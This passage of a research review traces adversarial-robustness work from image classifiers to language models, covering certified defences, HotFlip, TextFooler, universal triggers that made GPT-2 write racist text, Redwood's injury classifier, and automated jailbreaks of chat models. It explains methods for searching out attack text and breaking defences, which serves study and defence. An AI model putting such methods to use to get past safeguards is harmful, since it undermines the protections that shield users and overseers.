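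The main objection to the hopeful view was that part of the reported progress had never happened. Gilmer and colleagues' count of 18 overturned defences came from just three papers, which had shown each defence to be weaker than its developers claimed. In *RobustBench*, a project that ranks defences under a standard test, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues likewise warn that evaluation errors often lead researchers to overestimate robustness. Errors tend to make a defence look stronger because a badly built attack fails and raises the defence's score, whereas a successful attack produces a picture that anyone can check.

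Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot tried to reduce such errors with CleverHans, a free library of standard attacks and defences. A developer who used it could at least rule out a faulty implementation of a known attack. The three researchers did not think testing with the library could replace proof, because a real attacker might use a method the library lacks.

By 2022, Carlini thought the field had become very good at evaluating defences "if you try hard", but not at building them. In his slides, he noted that after more than six years of work on adversarial examples, researchers were still publishing defences "that are broken by undergrads". He contrasted this with symmetric-key cryptography, where the cipher AES was "basically perfect" in under six years.

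### Proofs in place of tests

An engineer who tests a model and finds n inputs that make it fail knows that at least n such inputs exist, but security requires knowing that at most n exist. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot expected such guarantees to come from verification, by which they meant a compelling argument that a system will behave properly under a broad range of circumstances.

They described two early verification programs. The first, by Xiaowei Huang and colleagues, tried to show that a classifier gave the same answer everywhere in a chosen neighbourhood of a picture. On large networks it worked only with strong assumptions, for instance that most units did not matter for a given picture, and it could miss an adversarial example that broke them. The second, Reluplex, handled much larger networks by exploiting the piecewise linear structure of networks of rectified linear units.

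Certified defences went further by building the proof into the model's design or training. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, for example, developed a method that accounts for every output the network could produce for inputs within the norm ball. The exact set of these outputs is too complicated to compute, so the method encloses it in a simpler, larger region. If every point in that region gives the right label, no perturbation within the budget can change the label. Training then adjusts the network so that more images pass this check.

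Because the check encloses the outputs in a larger region, it can reject a network that is actually safe. Suppose that an input value x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and that two units each copy it before the network subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but bounding each unit separately shows only that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Wong and Kolter's bounds are tighter than this, but they also overestimate the range of possible outputs, and over many layers the overestimate can grow until the check can prove very little.

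Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed, avoids looking inside the network. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each one, and returns the label that the network gives most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma). If the network gives the winning label to a fraction p of all noisy copies, the smoothed answer cannot change under any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

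$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The proof relies on the fact that moving the picture slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies around it by the same small amount, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. If 99% of the old cloud gave one label, a small move cannot make that label a minority. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The defender has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

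A radius of 1.16 covers an attacker who changes a single value from 0 to 1, but the usual attack on a photograph can make a much larger change, of length 12.2. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over the photograph moves each value by less than one of the 255 steps in an image file.

Certificates nevertheless did better than some experts had expected. In 2022, Carlini named certified robustness on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as the result that surprised him most. His next slides compared six years of work on robust networks with "one diffusion model". A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, learns to remove noise from pictures, so it suits a defence that adds noise.

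Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot had already identified two gaps that better certificates would not close. First, a defender has to specify the neighbourhood in advance, and an attacker may find a change outside it that preserves the picture's meaning. Second, a proof about one picture covers only that picture and its neighbours, but a deployed system needs to handle pictures nobody has seen yet, which is harder to prove.

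### Who has the advantage in principle

The three asked whether anyone could ever close the second gap, which led them to a theoretical question they left open. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, all classification methods have the same accuracy on new inputs, averaged over every possible dataset. If every way of labelling the unseen inputs is equally likely, the examples already seen give no information about the next one, so no method can beat guessing. Methods do better in practice because real data has patterns.

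Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot asked whether the theorem extends to attacks, and noted that its premise fails if the attacker makes only small perturbations. The theorem's average includes datasets in which a picture of a panda and an almost identical copy have different correct labels, but the rules of the attack exclude those datasets. The defender therefore knows that every altered picture has the same correct label as the original.

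They thought the attacker might have a fundamental advantage, because predicting the right answer for new inputs is inherently difficult. "If we are fortunate", the defender might instead have the advantage on a broad set of problems, and researchers could design methods with guarantees for them.

The argument is general enough to include language models, but it favors the defender because it limits the attacker. Someone who writes a jailbreak from scratch has no original input with a known correct answer, so the premise that helps the defender of an image classifier does not apply.

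### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Two months after that article, Goodfellow joined a project that removed the limit on the attacker. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, announced a contest to build a classifier that never makes a confident mistake, whatever picture an attacker sends. In the accompanying paper, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) wrote "We disagree" in response to the concern that one might expect no progress towards this goal, given how little the field had achieved on small perturbations.

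The organisers planned to make everything else easy. The classifier only had to tell birds from bicycles, and they threw out any picture that people found unclear, such as a bird riding a bicycle. The classifier could also abstain on anything an attacker sent, but it had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures.

Attackers would receive the defender's code and the trained model. They could submit photographs, computer renderings or composites, as long as every human judge agreed that the picture clearly showed a bird or clearly showed a bicycle. One confident mistake would break the defence. A review board would select promising defences. The first to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money, with the other half reserved for attackers.

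The organisers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks and planned to start the contest once somebody had clearly beaten those attacks. The contest's code repository, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists each score as the percentage of correct answers when a model could abstain on a fifth of the pictures.

| Model | Ordinary pictures | Shifted and rotated pictures | Small change to each value | Small Euclidean change |
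|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network trained on ImageNet (September 2018) | 100 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| TRADESv2 (January 2019) | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Adversarially trained network by Qin and Uesato (December 2019) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In fifteen months, defenders went from failing almost completely on two of the attacks to scoring perfectly on all three. According to *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the repository's front page, the organisers were checking the winning entry in April 2020 and preparing to launch the full contest.

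The full contest apparently never began. The repository was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a listing updated in December 2025. The perfect warm-up score is weak evidence about how the contest would have gone. Brown and colleagues had expected many "uninteresting defenses" that would withstand the three known attacks but fail against new ones, so they wanted a contest with live attackers.

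In March 2019, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a longer-running public forecast on the contest's larger goal, titled *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* The median forecast from 78 participants was 21 September 2026, with the middle half of the probability between August 2024 and July 2029. These figures are undated and participants could revise their answers over the years, so they are a poor guide to what anyone expected in 2019.

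### A forecast with numbers

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the safety agendas of 2016 and 2021, commissioned the clearest numerical forecast of the period. Forecasters predicted the best published results on four machine-learning tests as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One test was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In the usual version, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255. About 60 or 70 people on a platform called Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each test. They were not robustness researchers, but their predictions were easy to score.

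Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared the predictions with the results for the first year:

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4 | 66.6 |

Robustness was the only test where progress fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly.

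The forecasters missed the CIFAR-10 result by a small margin. It was towards the low end of what they thought likely but inside their 90% credible interval, the range they gave a 90% chance of containing the answer. The results on mathematics and exams fell outside the 90% intervals for those tests. Steinhardt's contrast between capabilities and safety also depends on one robustness test over one year.

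The forecasters' miss looks more serious given the age of the record. *Initial Query*, a page on Carlini's website, reproduces part of the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10, including a model from March 2021 with a robust accuracy of 66.56%. That matches Steinhardt's result for June 2022. If it is the same model, the record was already five months old when the forecasters made their predictions. They expected a gain of almost four percentage points within a year, and there was none.

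Steinhardt's follow-up, *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), scored only the predictions for mathematics and exams. The best result on MATH had risen from 6.9% to 69.6% in two years, which put it above the 2022 figure for CIFAR-10.

### The curve flattens

Carlini had followed the same numbers and for a time shared the forecasters' optimism. In a talk to alignment researchers, he showed a chart of the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks from 2020. Progress looked roughly linear up to 2020, and extending the line gave about 90% by the time of the talk. He said the chart had made him "pretty optimistic". The curve flattened over the four years after 2020, although researchers had by then written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples.

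The curve did not flatten completely. In the ranking on Carlini's website, which includes work from December 2022, the model from March 2021 comes seventh, so several later models had passed it. But the chart is still stronger evidence against the hopeful view than the broken defences are, because it includes only the best results and scores them all with the same strong test. Gradient masking, which can make weak defences look good, cannot explain why the strongest ones nearly stopped improving.

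Carlini suggested that the field might have set itself too hard a problem, since the attacker in these tests knows the entire model and may alter any pixel. His slides from 2022 had already separated three goals: general robustness, robustness against the worst possible attack, and robustness against practical attacks. He wrote "we still have a chance!" only beside practical attacks, and asked for more research on attacks and defences for practical systems. He had therefore given up much of the earlier hope before ChatGPT appeared, and his remaining hope depended on attackers being weaker than those researchers usually studied.

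In the later talk, he advised alignment researchers to choose problems that did not require solving adversarial examples first. When someone asked whether text would be easier to defend than images, he agreed that it might be, because an attacker has far fewer possibilities to work with in text than in a million continuous pixel values. However, he expected defences for text to be harder to check.

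## Does the weakness carry over from images to text?

Attacks on image classifiers rely on changes too small to see and on a gradient that shows which changes do harm. Text seems to offer neither, because it consists of separate words and replacing one with another is a visible change. Some researchers therefore expected text to be easier to defend than images. Others expected the weakness to carry over, because language models also learn from examples and nobody can test more than a small fraction of their possible inputs. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers attacked many models that take in text and found some evidence for both views.

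### Words have no small changes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents the token. From then on the model does arithmetic, as an image network does, and anyone who has its parameters can calculate a gradient.

An attacker has trouble following that gradient in text because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens occupies only 50,000 points in the space of possible embeddings. If the attacker moves the embedding of "good" a small step in the harmful direction, the new embedding almost certainly matches no token, so nobody can type it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) encountered this problem in an early attack on text, described in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They could set a pixel in an image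 to nearly any value, but in text they had to choose from a finite list of words.

Another obstacle is that changing one word can turn praise into criticism, whereas a tiny change to an image of a panda doesn't make it an image of something else. If an attacker replaces "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie", a classifier should change its answer. So anyone testing an attack on text needs a way to check that the correct answer hasn't changed.

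A finite list of words also helps the defender, who can sometimes check every possibility. In a sentence of 20 tokens, there are about a million ways to replace a single token, and a developer could test them all. This isn't possible with a photograph, because under the usual limit of 8/255 on changes to each pixel value, an image file can store up to 17<sup>150,528</sup> versions of one picture, a number with more than 185,000 digits.

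This advantage disappears quickly as the attacker is allowed to replace more tokens. Replacing two of the 20 tokens gives about 475 billion variants, and replacing all of them gives the 10<sup>94</sup> strings mentioned earlier. Neither the defender nor the attacker can try them all, so much depended on whether attackers could find the bad strings without an exhaustive search.

### Finding the harmful word

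Papernot and colleagues showed that the gradient was still useful even though no word lay exactly where it pointed. They trained a recurrent neural network, which processes text one word at a time, to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and then attacked it. For a word in the review, they calculated whether each of the 128 numbers in its embedding should go up or down to weaken the network's answer. They then searched a 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose embedding differed from the original's in the directions that best matched these, substituted it, and moved on to other words until the answer flipped. The attack succeeded on all of the roughly 2,000 reviews, with an average of 9 changes in 71 words.

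But the network was an easy target. The researchers attacked the same reviews they had used to train it, and it classified only 78% of new reviews correctly. The altered reviews were also clumsy. In one, the researchers replaced "I" with "Excellent" at the start of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." A person can still tell that the reviewer disliked the film, but also that something is wrong with the sentence. Papernot and colleagues left fixing the grammar to future work.

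Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a quick way to estimate the effect of every possible replacement at once. Suppose that an attacker considers replacing token a with token b. The embedding then jumps from e<sub>a</sub> to e<sub>b</sub>. If the gradient ∇L stayed the same over the whole jump, the change in the loss would be

$$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a)\cdot\nabla L$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the estimate in an equivalent form, with a separate on-off input for each character of the alphabet.

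A made-up sentiment classifier shows how this works. It gives each word two numbers, called its embedding, adds up the numbers for the whole sentence, and labels the sentence positive if the total is above zero. In "a good film", "good" has the embedding (1, 1) and the other two words have (0, 0). The total is 2, which the logistic formula converts into an 88% probability that the sentence is positive. That label is correct, so the loss is only about 0.13. The gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of "good" is (−0.12, −0.12), so the loss rises as either number falls.

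| Replacement for "good" | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | (1.5, 0.9) | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| fine | (0.8, 0.2) | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| solid | (0.9, −1.5) | +0.31 | +0.91 |
| bad | (−1, −1) | +0.48 | +2.00 |

The larger estimates are far too low, because the slope of the loss changes along the way, but they put the four words in the right order. A single gradient calculation can rank the whole vocabulary at every position in a sentence. Without it, an attacker would have to run the model about a million times to compare every one-token swap in a 20-token sentence.

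Replacing "good" with "solid" brings the total to −0.6, so the classifier wrongly labels a favourable sentence negative. Replacing "good" with "bad" raises the loss further, but the negative label is then correct. The formula does not account for meaning, so an attacker who wants a genuine mistake needs a separate rule to exclude words like "bad".

Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly avoided this difficulty by changing letters instead of words, since people can read through a typing error. They attacked a network that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics. In an article about the South African township of Soweto, they changed the last letter of "mood" to a P. The network had labelled the article "World" with 57% confidence, but after the change it labelled it "Sci/Tech" with 95%. By changing up to a tenth of the characters in an article, the researchers made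 the network give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles. The median accuracy of people labelling the articles fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

A misspelling can do this much damage because a network that builds words from characters may place the misspelled word next to an unrelated one. When the researchers changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words in the network's internal representation included "moral" and "coral".

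Attacks that replaced whole words were much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech, and tried one or two swaps per sentence on a film-review classifier. They could create only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences the classifier had got right, and judged them less of a threat. At the time, this was decent evidence that text would be easier to defend than images.

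Adversarial training gave mixed results. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the news classifier on altered articles, the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 69%, but the researchers called the remaining error unacceptable. The error rate on ordinary articles also fell slightly, whereas defences for image classifiers had often made accuracy on ordinary images worse.

### Whether the meaning survived

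Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, had much more success by replacing whole words. Their program, TextFooler, can change as many words as it needs to, and it uses only the model's answers and confidence scores, not its gradients. It first deletes each word in turn to measure how much the answer depends on it, then starts with the most influential word. It collects up to 50 close synonyms for that word, keeps those with the same part of speech, and discards any that change the meaning of the sentence too much according to another program. If none of the remaining synonyms changes the model's answer, TextFooler keeps the one that most lowers the model's confidence in that answer and moves on to the next word.

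Their main target was BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before and that developers could adapt to many tasks. The table gives BERT's accuracy before and after the attack and the average share of words that TextFooler changed, all in per cent.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 |
| Long film reviews | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
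| Business reviews on Yelp | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 |
| News topics | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 |
| Fake news detection | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5 |

In the last task, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

As with images, calculated changes did far more harm than random ones. When Jin and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words in the short film reviews, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. But their attacks did not transfer well, as two older networks still classified correctly about 85% of the long reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT. Adding altered texts to BERT's training data raised its accuracy under attack on the short reviews only from 11.5% to 18.7%.

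It was harder to tell whether the altered texts still fit their original labels. Jin and colleagues asked people to classify a sample of texts in both the original and altered versions. The labels matched for 92% of the short film reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs. Where people changed their answer, the model may have been right to change its answer too. Nobody had needed to correct for this with images. Some of the people's changed answers surely reflect ordinary inconsistency, and most of BERT's drop in accuracy on sentence pairs, from 89.4% to 4.0%, would remain even without the doubtful 15%.

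Jin and colleagues described the kinds of error that their own attack, TextFooler, made. In "One man shows the ransom money to the other", it replaced "shows" with "testify", which is a synonym of "show" only in a different sense. Replacing "kid" with "girl" can also change the correct answer when the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, because "a kid is running" does not imply that a girl is running.

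In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022), Chen and colleagues questioned whether an attack had to look natural and argued that researchers who cared about security should study what real attackers want. This applies the sceptics' criticism of the Lp threat model to text. If Chen and colleagues were right, studies of careful synonym swaps imposed a restriction that few real attackers face, and the 41 examples from HotFlip are weak evidence of safety. Their argument concerned filters and detectors, so it covers chat models only by implication.

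### Adding text instead of changing it

An attacker can avoid the problem of meaning by adding new text and leaving the original unchanged. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) took this approach with SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. A system has to answer each question by picking out words from the paragraph.

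Their program changed some details of a question, invented an answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. For a question about which city Tesla moved to in 1880 (Prague), it produced a sentence about someone called Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881. People corrected the grammar of these sentences and removed any that contradicted the right answer. The program then tried the remaining versions and added the most damaging one to the end of the paragraph.

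All 16 published systems that Jia and Liang tested did much worse. Their average F1 score, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with the correct one, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. On four systems, the researchers also tried adding arbitrary strings of words, chosen by a search program to do as much damage as possible, and the average fell to 6.7%. People's score fell by only 3.4 points, from 92.6%, when they saw a single added sentence chosen at random.

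The reading systems' errors were almost the opposite of the one in the panda picture. An image network changes its answer because of a difference that should not matter, while the reading systems ignored differences that did matter, such as the wrong name and the wrong year, because so many other words matched the question. Jia and Liang called the image networks oversensitive and the reading systems overstable. Both kinds of error count as adversarial examples under Goodfellow's broad definition, but fixing one could make the other worse.

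Jia and Liang retrained one system on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score under attack rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used a different set of invented answers, the score was only 39.2%. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject particular answers, much like an image network that resists only the attack it was trained on.

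Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a short piece of text that would mislead a model when added to any input. They improved the text word by word, using HotFlip's estimate averaged over many inputs. Adding three unrelated words to the front of every positive film review cut one network's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. For reading-comprehension systems, they built the added text around an answer they had chosen, and one system then gave that answer to nearly half of all questions that began with "who", "when" or "where". They pointed out that someone could plant such text on a web page to control the answers of a search engine or a home assistant.

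Adding a single word to the sentence pairs cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1% on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first. One of the most effective words was "nobody", which arguably changes what a sentence claims, but "championship" worked about as well. Wallace and colleagues traced the effect to the training data. Some words, "nobody" above all, appeared mostly in sentences that contradicted their partners, so the models had learned to treat those words as signs of a contradiction. Ilyas and colleagues had explained the weakness of image classifiers in much the same way that year.

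Wallace and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI that continues whatever text it receives. They could not expect it to write one exact sentence after every input, so they searched for a sequence that would make racist text in general more likely. They found a nonsensical six-token sequence, and 63 of 100 samples generated after it contained an explicitly racist statement. One token named a group of people, but that word alone led to such statements in only 2 of 100 samples. The researchers had calculated the sequence on a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, but it also produced explicit racism 58% of the time on a version about three times as large. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that the same sequence also worked on OPT-350M, a model from Meta.

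Wallace and colleagues' attack is the closest to an automated jailbreak of any attack on text from before ChatGPT. They used a gradient to find text that made a language model write something harmful, and the text also worked on models other than the one they had used to find it. The main difference from a jailbreak is that GPT-2 had not learned to refuse anything, so the attack made it much more likely to write what it could already write, without having to overcome any training against it.

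*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) criticises the earlier trigger sequences as meaningless and easy for a program to detect, and offers a method for generating triggers that look more like ordinary writing. This matters if a filter or a person inspects the input, but less if the attacker is the user and nobody else reads the text before it reaches the model.

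### A story writer that must never injure anyone

While most of these researchers wanted to break models or understand their mistakes, Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation in Berkeley, tried to build a system that would not break. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues chose a simple rule for a program that continues stories: the sentence it adds must not introduce a physical injury to any character. They treated a single breach as a catastrophe to practise for future systems whose failures might really be catastrophic.

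One language model, trained on fan fiction, proposed the next sentence. A second model, a classifier, scored each proposal and rejected any that seemed likely to involve an injury. The system failed if the classifier let through a sentence that involved one.

The researchers borrowed adversarial training from image research but dropped the norm ball, the limit on how much an attacker can change an input. As in the bird-or-bicycle contest, attackers were not restricted to small changes to an existing example, so they could write any story. No program could reliably decide whether a sentence introduced an injury, so the researchers gave up automatic labels, and people had to write most of the attacks and check all of them.

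Contractors first wrote failures by hand, which gave 1,492 training examples. GPT-3 then paraphrased these to produce another 12,514. Finally, contractors rewrote passages using a tool, which added 4,904. The tool highlighted the words with the largest gradients and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each lowered the classifier's score. It worked much like HotFlip, except that a person made sure the passage still described an injury.

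Adversarial training roughly doubled the average time contractors needed to find a failure in the classifier, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

The final classifier did not do measurably better than the original on ordinary stories. The researchers collected 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury, and each classifier missed 2 of those. Both missed so few because the researchers had made them extremely cautious. The classifiers also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but this hardly affected the quality of the stories, since the system could propose another sentence.

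Missing 2 injuries in 2,447 is about three nines of reliability (99.9%), in Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, yet a person looking for a failure could find one in under half an hour. The safety agendas had used image classifiers to describe the gap between average and worst-case performance, and that gap was just as clear in a system that wrote text.

The remaining failures were mostly milder. One passage that fooled the original classifier clearly said that a character had lost a hand. Among ten sampled passages that fooled the final classifier, the worst only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found failures involving direct injuries that the contractors had missed, so a skilled attacker could do more than the contractors' results suggest.

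Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* reports that the project aimed for a system that never produced an injury, as far as the team could tell, and fell short. The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger one to do substantially better but still leave them in much the same situation. The project was probably the most direct test before ChatGPT of the image researchers' main defence on a language model. Much as with images, attacks took more effort but still succeeded.

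### The first tests on chat models

Chat models differ from all these systems because their developers train them to refuse harmful requests. When ChatGPT appeared, people soon got past its refusals with hand-written jailbreaks, but it was not clear that a computer search could do the same. Carlini and colleagues tested this in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023) and found that existing text attacks were too weak to answer the question. They often failed even where the researchers could find a successful input by brute force, so their failure was no evidence that a model was safe.

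The same researchers also attacked chat models that accept pictures as well as text. They could easily make these models produce harmful text by altering the picture. They conjectured that better text attacks would give an attacker the same control over models that accept only text. This comparison is perhaps the best evidence on the discreteness argument, because it suggests that the models already had the weakness and that the inputs that expose it are harder to find in text.

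The conjecture was an explicit prediction, but it came half a year after the period this report covers. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues confirmed it by using an automated search to find text that made several chat models comply with requests they normally refuse.

Zico Kolter, one of Zou's co-authors, had earlier developed certified defences for image classifiers. In his December talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) said it was not very surprising that attacks worked on models whose parameters were public. He was shocked that the same text often worked on commercial models whose parameters the researchers had never seen. He did not know why, but he thought the most likely explanation was that the models had trained on similar data and had all learned patterns that help with prediction but mean nothing to people. This again resembles Ilyas and colleagues' account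 of images.

Kolter agreed that discreteness makes the attacker's search hard, because the problem has little structure that a search can exploit. He also saw some hope for defenders, because the search sometimes found wording that people had already discovered by hand. This suggested that there might be fewer useful attacks than the number of possible strings implies. He was less hopeful about known defences. On images, he said, ten years of work had brought little progress, and adversarial training had damaged ordinary performance so much that nobody accepted the trade-off.

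Carlini gave a similarly mixed answer when Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked him about text after the talk published as *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said text might be easier to defend than images, but defences would be harder to check. He could check an image defence in two days because the attacker only needs a wrong label, and gradient descent can search for one. A chat model's developer may want it never to explain how to build a bomb, but Carlini knew of no mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a reply does that and 0 otherwise. Researchers can search for a substitute outcome, such as a reply that begins by agreeing to help, but a model that resists that search may still comply with a differently worded request.

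In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) warned that faulty evaluations had held back research on images for a decade and could do the same to research on language models. They showed how easily the developers of a recently proposed defence for language models could overestimate it.

By October 2025 there was strong evidence that they were right. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using adaptive attacks that ranged from gradient-based search to attempts by people. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time. Text may still prove easier to defend than images, but people defending language models had tested against attacks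 that were too weak, the same mistake that people defending image classifiers had made earlier.

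## Would more capable models be harder to attack?

Models might become harder to attack without the defences in the previous sections, just by getting better at their ordinary tasks. An attacker needs the model to make a mistake, and a more accurate model has fewer mistakes to find. In Gilmer and colleagues' experiment with two spheres, the error rate limited how far away the nearest mistake could be. If real tasks were similar, more data, larger models and higher accuracy would also bring robustness. Few researchers made this forecast in writing before 2023, though FAR.AI later recalled it as a common assumption among people working on safety.

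Others expected that improving average performance would not improve worst-case performance, because a model can get better at common inputs while handling strange ones as badly as before. They made this claim about learned systems in general, so it covered language models by implication.

Both expectations can be partly right, because an attack can become harder without becoming impossible. If a model's error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, an attacker who submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong needs about a hundred times as many attempts, but still succeeds eventually. An attacker with a good search method may need far fewer.

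### Accurate networks and large networks

By 2017, several papers had reported that larger image networks were more robust. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) asked whether this was because the networks had more parameters or only because they were more accurate.

They first looked at why small perturbations succeed. A classifier gives each class a score and answers with the highest. Let Δ be the gap between the two highest scores for a picture. A small perturbation of size ε narrows this gap by roughly gε, where g depends on the network, so the attack succeeds if Δ is less than gε. The share of pictures that the attack can flip is then

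$$P(\Delta < g\varepsilon)\approx C\,g\,\varepsilon$$

where C measures how common near-ties are. If the attacker's budget doubles, the number of flipped pictures should also roughly double. Cubuk and colleagues found approximately this pattern in every network they tested with the usual gradient-based attacks, including linear models, adversarially trained networks and a network trained on random labels. A better network can have fewer near-ties, but the researchers found none that had eliminated them.

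On ImageNet photographs, changing pixel values by 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 255, a fifth of the smallest step in an image file, lowered every network's accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points. The most accurate network, which had no adversarial training, lost less accuracy than two adversarially trained networks did. So for very small changes, ordinary accuracy helped more than adversarial training.

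To separate accuracy from size, the researchers used a program that designs networks, trains each one briefly and learns which designs score well. Each design's score was its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack by the fast gradient sign method, with ε = 8/255. Across 9,360 networks, accuracy under attack rose strongly with ordinary accuracy but only weakly with the number of parameters. One of the best designs, with 3.5 million parameters, was more robust than a design with 4.9 million that the program had chosen for ordinary accuracy alone.

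This supports the hope that robustness comes with accuracy, but less than the strong correlation suggests. A network that mislabels a picture will usually mislabel the altered copy too, so an inaccurate network is unlikely to score well under attack. Among networks with ordinary accuracy above 85%, accuracy under attack still varied by 22 percentage points, and Cubuk and colleagues concluded that high ordinary accuracy was not enough to make a network robust. They scored the networks with a one-step attack, and stronger attacks might have ranked them differently.

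### How many parameters smoothness needs

Four years later, a theorem gave size a more direct role. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a model with p parameters that fits n training examples, each described by d numbers. They measured robustness by the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. With a constant of 1, moving the input by 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.1. Leaving out factors for noise and logarithms, their result is

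$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About n parameters are normally enough for a model to fit n examples, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least about √d, where d is the dimension of the input, so small changes to an input can have large effects on the output. To bring the constant down to about 1, the model needs around n·d parameters.

The proof starts with a single smooth function and random labels of +1 and −1. In a high-dimensional space, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it cannot be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share. One of those shares must be at most about e<sup>−d/L²</sup>, where L is the Lipschitz constant. The chance that the function fits all n labels is therefore at most about e<sup>−nd/L²</sup>. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e<sup>p</sup> meaningfully different functions.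 For there to be a reasonable chance that at least one of them fits the data, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula.

Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to ImageNet, which they took to have 14 million pictures of about 200,000 values each. Real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than that, so the two researchers assumed an effective dimension d of about 2,000, which makes n·d 28 billion. The networks trained to be robust on ImageNet had between 100 million and a billion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke raised the "tantalizing possibility" that robust ImageNet models did not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

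They called this discussion highly speculative, and the number depends heavily on the effective dimension. One estimate they cited puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, which would reduce n·d to 560 million, a size networks had already reached. They warned that such estimates may not suit their theorem, because data confined to a small region can behave as if it had more dimensions.

The theorem also makes size necessary for smoothness, but not sufficient. A model with n·d parameters can be smooth, but the proof does not show that training will find a smooth one. The law concerns the fit to training data and does not directly bound accuracy on new inputs under attack. It applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level in the data, so a developer can avoid this condition by stopping training early. A language model that sees most of its training text only once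 generally does not fit it that closely. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the result to data in which each example depends on the one before. The theorem still bounds a Lipschitz constant, which does not describe how likely a model is to answer a harmful request.

### Unfamiliar text and hostile text

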